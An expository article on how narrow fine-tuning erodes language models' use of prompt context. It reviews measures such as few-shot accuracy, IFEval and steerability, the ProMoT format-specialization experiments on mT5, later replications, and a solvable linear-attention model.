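# How narrow fine-tuning erodes a language model's ability to use information in context

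## Fine-tuning, context and how their interaction is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a general model into, for example, a medical question-answerer or a sorter of customer complaints. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, its effects can reach well beyond the task in the dataset. After fine-tuning on data with little variety, many models make poorer use of the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model to work from. The prompt may contain a few worked examples, a document, a list of requirements or a description of someone's point of view. This decline can happen while the score on the trained task is still rising.

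Researchers have measured the effect in several ways, and their results do not always agree. This is partly because different papers use "in-context learning" to mean quite different abilities.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. It gives every possible next token a probability. For the text "So long and thanks for", an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), it might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a special token that ends the response. Language models answer questions, translate letters and write code by repeating this process.

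The weights get their values during pretraining, when the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large collection of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the prompt changes between uses.

The information in a model's answer can therefore come from its weights or from the prompt. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state without help from the prompt, such as that Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*. But if someone pastes in the minutes of last night's parish council meeting and asks who chaired it, the model has to get the name from the prompt. Most requests draw on both sources, and the two can conflict.

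*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes how a network draws on the prompt and on stored knowledge. Certain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, copy material from the prompt. Feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, add stored knowledge. An answer can depart from the supplied text because the heads fail to retain what they copied or because the feed-forward layers overwrite it. The prompt can also easily override stored knowledge. The paper reports an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which placing an irrelevant passage before a question made six models disregard their unaided answers in over 60% of cases.

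In-context learning means doing a task from examples or descriptions in the prompt, with no change to the weights, so nothing stays in the model after the conversation ends. The standard labels for these prompts come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a small number of them (typically 10 to 100 in that paper, often fewer since). On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

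Chat assistants add a system prompt and a chat template to what the user types. The system prompt is text from the developer that comes before the user's text and sets the model's role and tone. The chat template is the set of special markers that identify which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. These markers matter a good deal, although ordinary users never see them.

### Kinds of further training

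A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does little else. Jurafsky and Martin show an early GPT model that received a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. The developer collects prompts with a target response for each and trains the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. For a prompt $x$ with target $y^*$, training lowers the loss

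$$-\log \pi(y^* \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the target. The loss is smallest when that probability is one. Nothing in the formula refers to prompts outside the dataset. What happens to the model's behaviour on those is left to the shared weights.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of a single target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses is better, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements as a numerical reward, and the language model then trains on its own responses to increase that reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the answer and provide the reward, which is possible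 in much of mathematics.

Reward training usually comes with a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when they are identical. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this number from the reward, so that the model pays for drifting from its starting point:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

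Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training, and a larger $\beta$ lets training change the model more. At the optimum, each response's original probability is multiplied by $\exp(\beta r)$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the starting model assigns equal probability to two answers and the first has a reward one point higher, the trained model favours the first by about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and about 148 to 1 at $\beta = 5$. Developers can also limit change through replay, which mixes earlier material, such as the model's own old answers, into the fine-tuning data to preserve old behaviour.

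Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix, so training changes far fewer numbers. People often recommend it as a way to avoid side effects, with some justification, but comparisons with full fine-tuning are rarely like for like, because a model trained with LoRA may forget less simply because it has learned less. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on question-and-answer data from SmolInstruct, a collection of chemistry tasks. Full fine-tuning raised the chemistry score from 19.3 to 59.7 and cut the average on general tests from 42.2 to 33.6. With LoRA, the general average held at 42.7, but the chemistry score reached only 28.6.

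### Four abilities and their measures

The first ability is learning a task from examples. A prompt might read "copse: wood; tarn: lake; beck:", where the right continuation is "stream". Researchers usually measure this ability by few-shot accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly when the prompt includes a few solved ones. But few-shot accuracy doesn't measure only learning from the examples. Jurafsky and Martin point out that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, which suggests that examples often mainly show the model which task to do and what the output should look like. Few-shot accuracy is most informative when compared with the zero-shot score, which is accuracy on the same questions without examples. If both fall by the same amount after fine-tuning, the examples may still help as much as before.

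Finding and using supplied text is a different matter. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter hides one sentence in a long and irrelevant document, for instance that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and then asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, score the response by recall:

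$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{expected keywords that appear in the output}}{\text{all expected keywords}}.$$

The score for each test is the fraction of keywords that appear in the first 100 tokens of the output, so an output with three keywords out of four scores 0.75. Scores are averaged over 400 tests, which place the sentence at different depths in documents of different lengths.

The hidden sentence contradicts nothing the model has stored, so the test doesn't show what happens when the context and the model's stored knowledge disagree. To test that, researchers give the model a false document, such as "This guidebook places the Eiffel Tower in Rome", and ask, "According to the guidebook, where is the Eiffel Tower?" The share of answers that follow the text is the model's context reliance, and when the question asks what the document says, it is also the model's accuracy. When the question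 doesn't include words like "according to the guidebook", high context reliance isn't clearly good. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) argues that rejecting a terse, unsupported falsehood is the calibrated response. The document's style also matters. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, models followed fluent, coherent false passages 96% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) adds that such conflicts hardly affect performance on tasks that need little stored knowledge but substantially harm it on tasks that need a lot, so a single conflict score can't represent every use of a document.

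Instruction following here means meeting a prompt's explicit requirements, such as length, format or required words. The standard test is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts, covering 25 types of requirement that a short program can check. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the name, location and year as numbered items in fewer than 487 words. Under the strict prompt-level pass rate, a response counts only if it meets every requirement in its prompt. The program can wrongly fail a response. For example, a model told to end an email with a certain postscript may put it in bold, and the added asterisks break the match. A looser score therefore also accepts a response that passes after the checker removes the asterisks or the first or last line. GPT-4 passed 76.9%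 of the prompts on the strict measure in 2023. By 2026, small open models were close behind. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports 73.0% for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, answering without a reasoning trace. IFEval does not check whether an answer is true, so an essay full of errors passes if it has the required number of paragraphs.

The last ability is adopting a described viewpoint. A prompt for it could be: "Answer as someone who puts family obligations before personal ambition. Should Ana take the job abroad, (A) yes or (B) no?" A model's in-context steerability is how well instructions or examples in the prompt move it away from its default answers, meaning those it gives when the prompt does not say which viewpoint or style to use. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, put each question to the model under two opposed instructions,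 one for each side, and count the question as steerable only if the model favours the requested answer both times. They also swap the order of the options and average the results, because models can favour whichever option comes first. If each instruction were counted separately, a model that always chose "yes" would score half even though the instructions had no influence on it, whereas under the joint count it scores zero. A model that favours one side by default can still get a perfect score if it follows both instructions.

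### Why the scores come apart

Since these tests measure different abilities, a model can get worse at one and stay level, or improve, on another. For example, it might lose the ability to write exactly three paragraphs but still be able to copy a sentence hidden in a document. Even a single measure, such as few-shot accuracy, can fall on some tasks and rise on others. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured few-shot accuracy in three families of models before and after general instruction tuning. On tasks where the examples in the prompt had to shift the model toward something specific, such as one person's opinions, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The two sets of tasks differ in whether the examples draw out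 something the model can already do or have to override what it would otherwise say.

Other pairs of measures also fail to improve together. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), worked examples improved answers from supplied documents overall, but made Llama 2 70B keep wrong remembered answers more often on two of the datasets. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that careful selection of training data raised scores on knowledge tests without a matching gain on IFEval. In the simplified network of *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), full fine-tuning can reach the lowest possible zero-shot error on a task while worsening few-shot performance on the same task.

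A score can also fall because the answer is in the wrong format. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two common ways to score a multiple-choice question. The evaluator can have the model write an answer and search the text for the right letter, or can check whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. With the first method, a model that doesn't follow the expected format gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) notes that when a model must write its answer in a chat, its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, depends on whether it still produces a clean A, B, C or D.

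The two methods can give very different results. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three models on short factual answers. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while scores on MMLU, which they marked by probability, fell by 0.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the share of responses from which their program could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45%. In the extreme case, a model produces the answer format of its fine-tuning data even when the prompt requires a different one. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) call this format specialization in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*.

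Such failures are more than artefacts of marking. A model that answers "True" when asked for a summary has failed the user, and form is what IFEval tests. Marking by probability is also limited, because it shows that the right option outranks the listed alternatives but not whether the model would ever write it.

### Loss and suppression

A recurring question in the experiments is whether fine-tuning has caused an ability to be lost or suppressed, since both can produce the same low score. An ability is lost if the model must learn it again, and suppressed if a changed prompt or a few training steps bring it back.

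Changing the prompt gives cleaner evidence of suppression than further training does, because the weights stay the same. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B-Chat on hidden sentences and measured a recall of 0.921 with its chat template and 0.958 without it. The difference is small, but the weights evidently still held whatever the model needed for the higher score. Recovery after a few training steps is harder to interpret, because those steps may have taught the ability again. The case for suppression is stronger if a comparable model that never had the ability needs much longer to acquire it, or if the extra training data contain nothing that resembles the test. Failure to recover the ability proves little with either method, because the experimenter may not have found the right prompt.

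The distinction matters most to whoever has to repair the model. It may make no difference to users, because they can't use an ability that returns only without the chat template if their product always applies one.

### How narrow is narrow?

Narrow fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data with little variety in task, answer format or viewpoint. Narrowness is a matter of degree, and a dataset can be narrow in one respect and wide in another. *System X* (2026) partly illustrates this range by comparing two fine-tuned versions of a very small Qwen3 model on 200 IFEval prompts. The starting model passed 55.5%, and the two versions passed 52.0% and 45.0%. The paper says the weaker version likely scored lower because it trained on a larger share of short, templated responses. A KL term meant to protect the model's replies did not prevent the drop.

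Broad instruction tuning is toward the other end of the range. It is supervised fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, from translation to meal planning, and it serves as a comparison for the narrow cases. If a model also loses some use of its context after broad tuning, a lack of variety in tasks cannot be the full explanation. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that common open instruction datasets contain few examples whose answers really depend on text supplied by the user, so a dataset that covers hundreds of topics may still give a model little practice in using its context.

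## A model trained to answer only True or False

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "format specialization" in a study that came out in 2022 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. In it, they trained a model on a dataset in which every answer was "True" or "False", which is about as little variety as a dataset's answers can have. The study remains a good place to start, partly because the model's failures are easy to recognise.

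The dataset, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), has 2,490 training examples. Each pairs a passage with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows from the passage. An example in the same style is "High winds stopped the Mull ferry on Tuesday. question: The ferry ran all week. Is it true or false? answer:", with "False" as the target. The model was mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion weights that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Wang and colleagues trained it for up to 1,000 steps of 64 examples, or about 26 passes through the dataset, and kept the version with the best RTE accuracy. Accuracy rose from 47.7%, roughly chance level, to 92.1%.

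### Scores on eight other tasks

They then tested the model on eight tasks outside its fine-tuning data, with one or four solved examples in each prompt. In the two classification tasks, the model judges whether a passage commits its author to a statement (CB) and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC). In TriviaQA and Web Questions, it answers factual questions without a source text. The other four tasks are translating English into German and into Romanian, and summarizing news articles (XSum) and how-to guides (WikiLingua).

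The table gives the scores when the prompt includes one example. Its last two columns come from separate training runs of the same original model, one on multiple-choice science questions (OpenbookQA) and one on RTE mixed with English-to-French translation. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy for CB and WiC, exact matches for the factual questions, and overlap with a reference text for translation and summarization.

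| Task | Before fine-tuning | After RTE | After OpenbookQA | After RTE and French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 46.43 | 73.21 | 0.00 | 80.36 |
| WiC | 49.69 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 51.10 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 15.76 |
| Web Questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 9.70 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| English to Romanian | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| XSum | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
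| WikiLingua | 4.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Average | 17.52 | 15.43 | 0.00 | 20.06 |

Training on RTE left six of the eight scores at or near zero. More examples in the prompt did not help. With four examples, the TriviaQA score fell from 19.02 to 0.11. When given an article about Lewis Hamilton's win at the Italian Grand Prix and asked for a one-sentence summary, the model answered "True".

Yet the average falls only from 17.52 to 15.43, and a developer who looked at nothing else might accept that drop in exchange for an accurate RTE model. CB and WiC make up more than two thirds of the starting average, because guessing between two labels scores about 50 while a poor translation scores about 4. They are also the two tasks whose answers the model had just learned to give, although CB also allows "Neither". On CB's test set of only 56 questions, the model went from 26 right answers to 41,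 and in the average those 15 answers offset about three fifths of the points lost on the six other tasks. WiC stayed at 50%, the score expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

The OpenbookQA run confirms this reading. The model learned to answer with a letter from A to D, which is useless on all eight tests, and its average dropped to 0.00. Scores on TriviaQA, translation and summarization were about as low as after training on RTE. The RTE model's average was higher, at 15.43, almost entirely because "True" and "False" happen to be valid answers on CB and WiC.

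The zeros for translation and summarization deserve less weight than those for factual questions, since mT5 was already poor at translation and summarization before this training. The TriviaQA score fell even further in T5.1.1 XXL, a related model pretrained in English, from 34.15 to 0.02 after the same kind of training on RTE.

### Format first, content later

The collapse happened quickly. Wang and colleagues measured how often the model answered "True" or "False" to prompts from other tasks during RTE training. The share reached 90% on TriviaQA after 300 steps and was above 99% on English-to-German translation after 500.

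They suspected that the model learns the format of the answers before it learns how to choose between them, and they used gradients to test this. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so two datasets with the same gradient would change the model in the same way at that point in training.

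First, they made a copy of RTE and shuffled its labels. The passage about the ferry might now carry the label "True". The labels are still the same two words in the same proportions, but the passage no longer helps predict the label, so a model can learn the format from this copy but nothing about entailment.

Next, they took a batch of passages and computed the gradient twice, once with the real labels ($g$) and once with the shuffled ones ($g_{\text{format}}$). They compared the two by cosine similarity,

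$$\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{format}} \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Finally, they trained the model on the real RTE data and repeated the comparison at later steps, on several of the weight matrices in the model's last layer.

The similarity was close to 1 before training and had dropped to about 0.2 by step 400. Most of the drop came after step 300, when the share of "True" and "False" answers on TriviaQA had already levelled off.

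To see roughly what these numbers mean, suppose the real gradient is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a format part $f$ and a content part $c$, and the shuffled labels produce only $f$. The similarity is then $\lVert f \rVert / \sqrt{\lVert f \rVert^2 + \lVert c \rVert^2}$. The content part is about a fifth the size of the format part at a similarity of 0.98, and about five times its size at 0.2.

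At step 0, correct and shuffled labels push training in almost the same direction, so the model must be learning little besides the format. The similarity at step 400 is harder to interpret. By then the model has started to learn which answer is correct, and shuffled labels would push it to unlearn that, which would lower the similarity even if the model were still learning the format. The counts of "True" and "False" answers are better evidence that the model has largely learned the format by then.

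Stopping training early is therefore probably a poor defence. If the model learns the format before the skill, stopping early leaves it with much of the damage and only part of the skill.

### Learning the format outside the model

If the format is learned first, it might be possible to store it somewhere other than the model's weights. Wang and colleagues built their remedy, Prompt Tuning with Model Tuning (ProMoT), on this idea. It uses a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed before the input, where vectors for ordinary words would otherwise go. Training can adjust these vectors freely, so they need not correspond to any words.

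The first stage freezes the model's weights and trains only the soft prompt, which is 100 vectors long, on the RTE data. This alone gives an accuracy of 91.3%. The second stage freezes the soft prompt but leaves it in place, and trains the weights as usual. Because the soft prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", changing the weights to produce those words would gain little, so the changes should mostly improve the choice between them. Users of the trained model keep the soft prompt for RTE and remove it for other tasks.

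RTE accuracy was 92.8% after ProMoT and 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. That is a difference of two answers on a test set of 277 questions, so the methods are about equal on the trained task. They differ much more on other tasks. With one example in the prompt, the ProMoT model scored 17.64 on TriviaQA, almost the same as before fine-tuning, and its XSum score rose slightly from 6.41 to 7.02. However, its English-to-German translation score fell from 3.97 to 2.02. After training on OpenbookQA, the average was 17.40 with ProMoT and zero with ordinary fine-tuning.

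For a model trained only to translate English into French, "format" includes the language of the answer. When the prompt asked for German, the ordinarily fine-tuned model wrote French, and its German and Romanian scores were both below 1. Fine-tuning with ProMoT instead raised the German score from the original model's 3.97 to 15.52 and the Romanian score from 1.82 to 18.54. French data can evidently teach mT5 something about translation in general, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model can use that skill only in French.

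This bears only indirectly on whether the old abilities were lost or suppressed, because ProMoT prevents the damage rather than repairing a damaged model. It therefore can't show that the ordinarily fine-tuned model still had those abilities, though some of that model's failures suggest that it did. When the prompt asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, the French-trained model repeated the question, answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin" and then carried on with more questions and answers. Exact matching counts this output as wrong, even though it contains the correct answer.

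Wang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of ProMoT. When they trained the soft prompt and the weights together on RTE, the model scored 0.75 on TriviaQA and zero on both translation and summarization. So the extra vectors do not help by themselves; they have to learn the format before the weights start to change. A fixed soft prompt of random numbers did about as badly, with a TriviaQA score of 0.83. A rival explanation for ProMoT's success is that the model merely learns to associate "True" and "False" with an unusual prefix and goes back to normal without it. The random prompt's result makes this less likely, because a random prefix could also serve as that signal, though it does not supply the format.

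Adding a solved RTE example to every training input failed most completely. One might expect this to keep the model in the habit of reading examples. TriviaQA scored 0.03. The likely reason is that the added example always has "True" or "False" as its answer, like every target, so the model can learn the format without looking at the example at all. (Added to ProMoT, the same examples did help: the average on the eight tasks rose from 20.10 to 22.26.)

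The result also depends on what learns the format in the first stage. For the French translation task, the researchers replaced the soft prompt in that stage with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The model then scored about 5 on TriviaQA, compared with 13.63 for the soft prompt and 0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Two tasks at once

Training on a mixture of RTE and French translation preserved most of the model's TriviaQA score, even with ordinary fine-tuning and though neither dataset contains trivia questions. The score fell from 17.58 to 0.15 after training on RTE alone and to 0.03 after French alone, but only to 15.76 after training on both. The Web Questions score did not change. A model trained on the mixture has to use the prompt to tell whether to answer "True" or write a French sentence, and that seems to have been enough to preserve short factual answers.

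It was not enough for every task. The XSum score fell from 6.41 to 0.44 and the German translation score from 3.97 to 0.88. The average is misleading again, this time because a 34-point gain on CB raised it to 20.06.

Putting a solved example in each training input had not helped with RTE alone, but it did help with two tasks in the mixture. WikiLingua recovered from 0.72 to 4.33, close to its original 4.59, and Romanian translation reached 5.62. This fits the explanation above, since the example now shows what kind of answer to produce, so using it helps the model. Wang and colleagues got the best average, 26.17, by combining these examples with ProMoT and a separate soft prompt for each task.

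### Tests on later models

All these experiments used models from 2022 or earlier with fewer than 15 billion weights. Most used the T5 family, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. Today's chat models are nearly all decoder-only, so a single stack of layers does both. Wang and colleagues included one decoder-only model, Google's PaLM 8B, but trained it on French translation rather than RTE. Its TriviaQA score fell from 44.69 to 37.09, a much smaller loss than in mT5. Scores fell much further on the tasks most similar to the training task, from 23.85 to 3.77 on German translation and from 19.89 to 4.02 on Romanian. PaLM 8B was also much better than mT5 at these tasks before fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of a stronger starting model.

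*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) is the closest thing to a replication on a decoder-only model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 examples of a single classification task, such as judging whether an Amazon review is positive, and then asked it to summarize articles or write questions, with solved examples in the prompt. Scores were almost zero, and the outputs were mostly classification labels. So the collapse is not peculiar to T5, and it can happen after two passes through the data instead of 26.

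Yang and colleagues noticed that all their prompts began with the same characters, which might have led the model to respond to a new task as if it were the one it had trained on. With a second set of prompts without a shared opening, the model trained on Amazon reviews produced summaries, though it still could not write questions. Part of the damage therefore depended on the prompts' shared opening.

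Yang and colleagues also tried adding solved examples to the training inputs. For models trained on classification, this improved later scores on summarization and question writing, but it did nothing for mT5 trained on RTE. The amount of training may explain the difference. Llama-2-7B was trained on 4,000 inputs in total and mT5 on up to 64,000, so Llama-2-7B may have become less fixed on the answer format. No one has tested this directly. The added examples also generally made the models worse at the classification task itself, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because a model can copy a label from the examples instead of working out the answer.

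*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) extended the comparison to Llama-3-8B and to OLMo-1B, a small open model with public versions from many points in its pretraining. With four examples in the prompt, training on classification lowered scores on text-writing tasks by 61.4% on average. Training on text-writing tasks changed classification scores by 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

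That asymmetry is less informative than it looks. Sun and Dredze scored classification by probability, so a model that had stopped producing labels would lose nothing. They also point out that the original models were mostly guessing on these tasks. Neither problem applied to the writing tasks. The experiment does show that classification training causes damage at every stage of pretraining they examined.

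Their other experiment is closer to a null result. They tested each fine-tuned model on its own task with three forms of prompt: the form used in training, a plain English instruction, and a bare input with no description of the task. Llama-3-8B did about as well with the instruction as with the training form, but early versions of OLMo did much better when the prompt matched the training form. More pretraining thus seems to make a model less dependent on the exact wording used in fine-tuning. However, the experiment didn't change the task, so a model could do well on it and still answer "True" when asked for a summary.

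In a more recent experiment, reported in *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the label words from training altogether. They added a small layer that turns a language model's internal state into a probability, for example that a patient will die within 30 days, and trained the model only to make that probability accurate. The loss involved no text, so the model had no answer format to learn, but its writing still got worse. Agreement between its text and the extra layer's predictions declined from the start, and after the eleventh pass through the data the model produced almost nothing but gibberish, such as long runs of "Pom Pom Pom".

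A model that answers every prompt with a label word such as "True" learned to do so from its training targets, and removing those targets removes that symptom. It does not protect the model's ability to write, because nothing in the loss then maintains that ability. Gibberish looks more like the ability has been lost than suppressed, though only an attempt to recover it could settle the question. When Yoon and colleagues trained the model to write explanations alongside the probabilities, at least 97.6% of its responses had the required structure.

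The best evidence for suppression comes from models that take both images and text. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained LLaVA-OneVision to count objects in pictures and then had it write captions. After 1,000 steps of training its feed-forward layers, the model's captions had become counts, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo", although it still recognised what was in the pictures.

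The researchers measured the shift by averaging the highest probability that the model gave to any number word at each position in a caption. Across training steps and methods, this average rose with the losses on eight unrelated benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The model regained some of the abilities it had lost by learning to count when it next trained on a different skill, even though the new data contained none of the old tasks. This recovery is hard to explain if the earlier training had erased those abilities.

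Zhu and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the damage. They trained the model on five skills in turn, including counting and identifying birds. When they updated the whole language model, it gained 31.8 points on the skills and lost 23.3 on the unrelated benchmarks. When they updated only the attention layers, it gained 24.9 and lost 0.6. With the same change, Qwen2.5-VL went from losing 24.6 points on the unrelated benchmarks to gaining 0.6, and it learned the skills almost as well. LLaVA-NeXT still lost 7.7 points, compared with 35.9 before. These benchmarks consist of questions about images, charts and documents and do not test learning from examples in the prompt, so the results are not directly comparable to those on mT5. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* provides the nearest recent evidence on that ability. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on humanities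 questions without examples lowered its accuracy when it was given seven examples, but training only one set of attention weights did not.

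## A small attention model in which the loss can be calculated

Experiments on full-sized models show that fine-tuning can ruin few-shot performance, but they rarely show which weights are responsible. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Chungpa Lee, Jy-yong Sohn and Kangwook Lee study a network with a single attention layer, which is small enough for them to calculate its best weights and its errors exactly. The network outputs only a number, so it has no answer format to keep repeating, as mT5 did with "True" and "False". Fine-tuning can still destroy its ability to learn from examples in its context.

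### The task and the network

A task is a list of $d$ numbers, $\theta$. Each input $x$ is also a list of $d$ numbers, and the right answer is $y = \theta^\top x + e$, where $e$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For instance, $x$ could hold six measurements of a house and $y$ its price, all relative to the local average. Then $\theta$ gives how much each unit of a measurement adds to the price. A town where buyers value the measurements differently is a different task.

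A few-shot prompt lists $n$ houses with their prices, followed by one whose price the network must predict. Each house is a column of a matrix:

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \cdots & 1 & 1 \\ x_1 & \cdots & x_n & x \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The zero at the bottom right stands in for the missing price. A zero-shot prompt contains only the last column.

In an ordinary attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how much weight each token receives, and the value matrix determines what the token contributes. Lee, Sohn and Lee merge the query and key matrices into one matrix, $Q$, and keep a separate value matrix, $V$. They also leave out the softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one, which is why they call the layer linear. It computes

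$$f(Z) = Z + \frac{1}{n+1}\, V Z Z^\top Q Z,$$

and the bottom-right entry of the result is the prediction.

Most entries of the two matrices are zero or have no effect in the solutions below. Four parts matter: a vector $v$ and a number $c$ from the value matrix, and a matrix $A$ and a number $q$ from the query-key matrix. In terms of these, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \left(v^\top x_i + c\,y_i\right)\left(q + x_i^\top A\, x\right),$$

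where column $n+1$ is the house in question, with its price set to zero. The second bracket is a column's score. It depends on how similar the column is to the house in question, as measured by $A$, plus a constant $q$ that is the same for every column. The first bracket is what the column contributes. With no examples, the sum has a single term:

$$\hat y = (v^\top x)(q + x^\top A x).$$

All errors below are mean squared errors. No predictor can get below $\sigma^2$, because the noise is unpredictable.

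### Why the pretrained network needs examples

The model of pretraining is simple. The network sees prompts with $m$ examples, each prompt from a new random task, and training minimizes the average error. Building on a theorem by Ahn and colleagues, Lee, Sohn and Lee show that for very large $m$ the best weights are $v = 0$, $q = 0$, $c = 1$ and $A = \Sigma^{-1}$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how widely they vary and how they vary together. The prediction becomes

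$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} x.$$

The network adds up the known prices, each multiplied by its house's similarity to the new one. As the number of examples grows, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\Sigma\theta$, the two covariance matrices cancel, and the prediction approaches $\theta^\top x$. The network can therefore predict the town's prices from the prompt, although its weights don't contain $\theta$.

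Without examples, the only price in the prompt is the placeholder zero, so the network predicts zero for every input. Zero is the best prediction it can make, because a task $\theta$ and its opposite $-\theta$ are equally likely during pretraining, and a house without a price does not indicate which one applies. The zero-shot error is therefore $\sigma^2 + \theta^\top\Sigma\theta$.

The results are easier to compare in a small case with $d = 6$, the identity matrix as covariance (six independent measurements, each with variance one), no noise, and a task vector $\theta_0$ of length 1. Before fine-tuning, the zero-shot error is 1. With $n$ examples in context, the error is $(7n+1)/(n+1)^2$, which is 2 for one example, 1 for five, 0.32 for twenty and 0.07 for a hundred.

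This network does worse with one to four examples than with none. GPT-3, by contrast, improved on CoQA with a single example. Lee, Sohn and Lee attribute the drop to pretraining with a large, fixed number of examples, and say it may disappear if pretraining also includes short prompts.

### Training all the weights

A developer now wants good predictions for one town without having to list examples each time, so fine-tuning minimizes the zero-shot error on $\theta_0$. If all the weights can change, one optimal solution is $v = w\theta_0$, $q = 1/w$ and $A = 0$, for any positive number $w$. The zero-shot prediction is then $(w\theta_0^\top x)(1/w) = \theta_0^\top x$, and the error is $\sigma^2$, the lowest any predictor can achieve.

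The similarity matrix $A$ is now zero. The right answer is proportional to $x$, but the term containing $A$ in the zero-shot prediction multiplies $v^\top x$ by a quantity that grows with the square of $x$. Any similarity measure left over from pretraining would therefore add an error, so training that reaches the exact optimum has to remove it.

Now put the examples back in the prompt. Every column gets the same score, $1/w$, whether or not its house resembles the new one. The prediction is

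$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\left[\theta_0^\top x + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\theta_0^\top x_i + \frac{y_i}{w}\right)\right].$$

The first term still contains the correct answer, but the network divides it by $n+1$. The other terms are unrelated to the new house and average out to zero over many examples. With unlimited examples, the prediction is zero and the error on any task is $\sigma^2 + \theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, the same as the pretrained network's error with no examples.

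This applies to the trained task too, and it is the paper's most surprising result. One might expect fine-tuning on one town to hurt predictions for others, but here correct examples from the right town ruin a prediction that was perfect without them. In the six-dimensional case, the few-shot error on $\theta_0$ is

$$\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\left(n + \frac{(w+1)^2}{w^2}\right).$$

For $w = 1$, a single example raises the error from 0 to 1.25. The error is still 1.09 with twenty examples and approaches 1 as more are added. Examples raise the error for every positive $w$.

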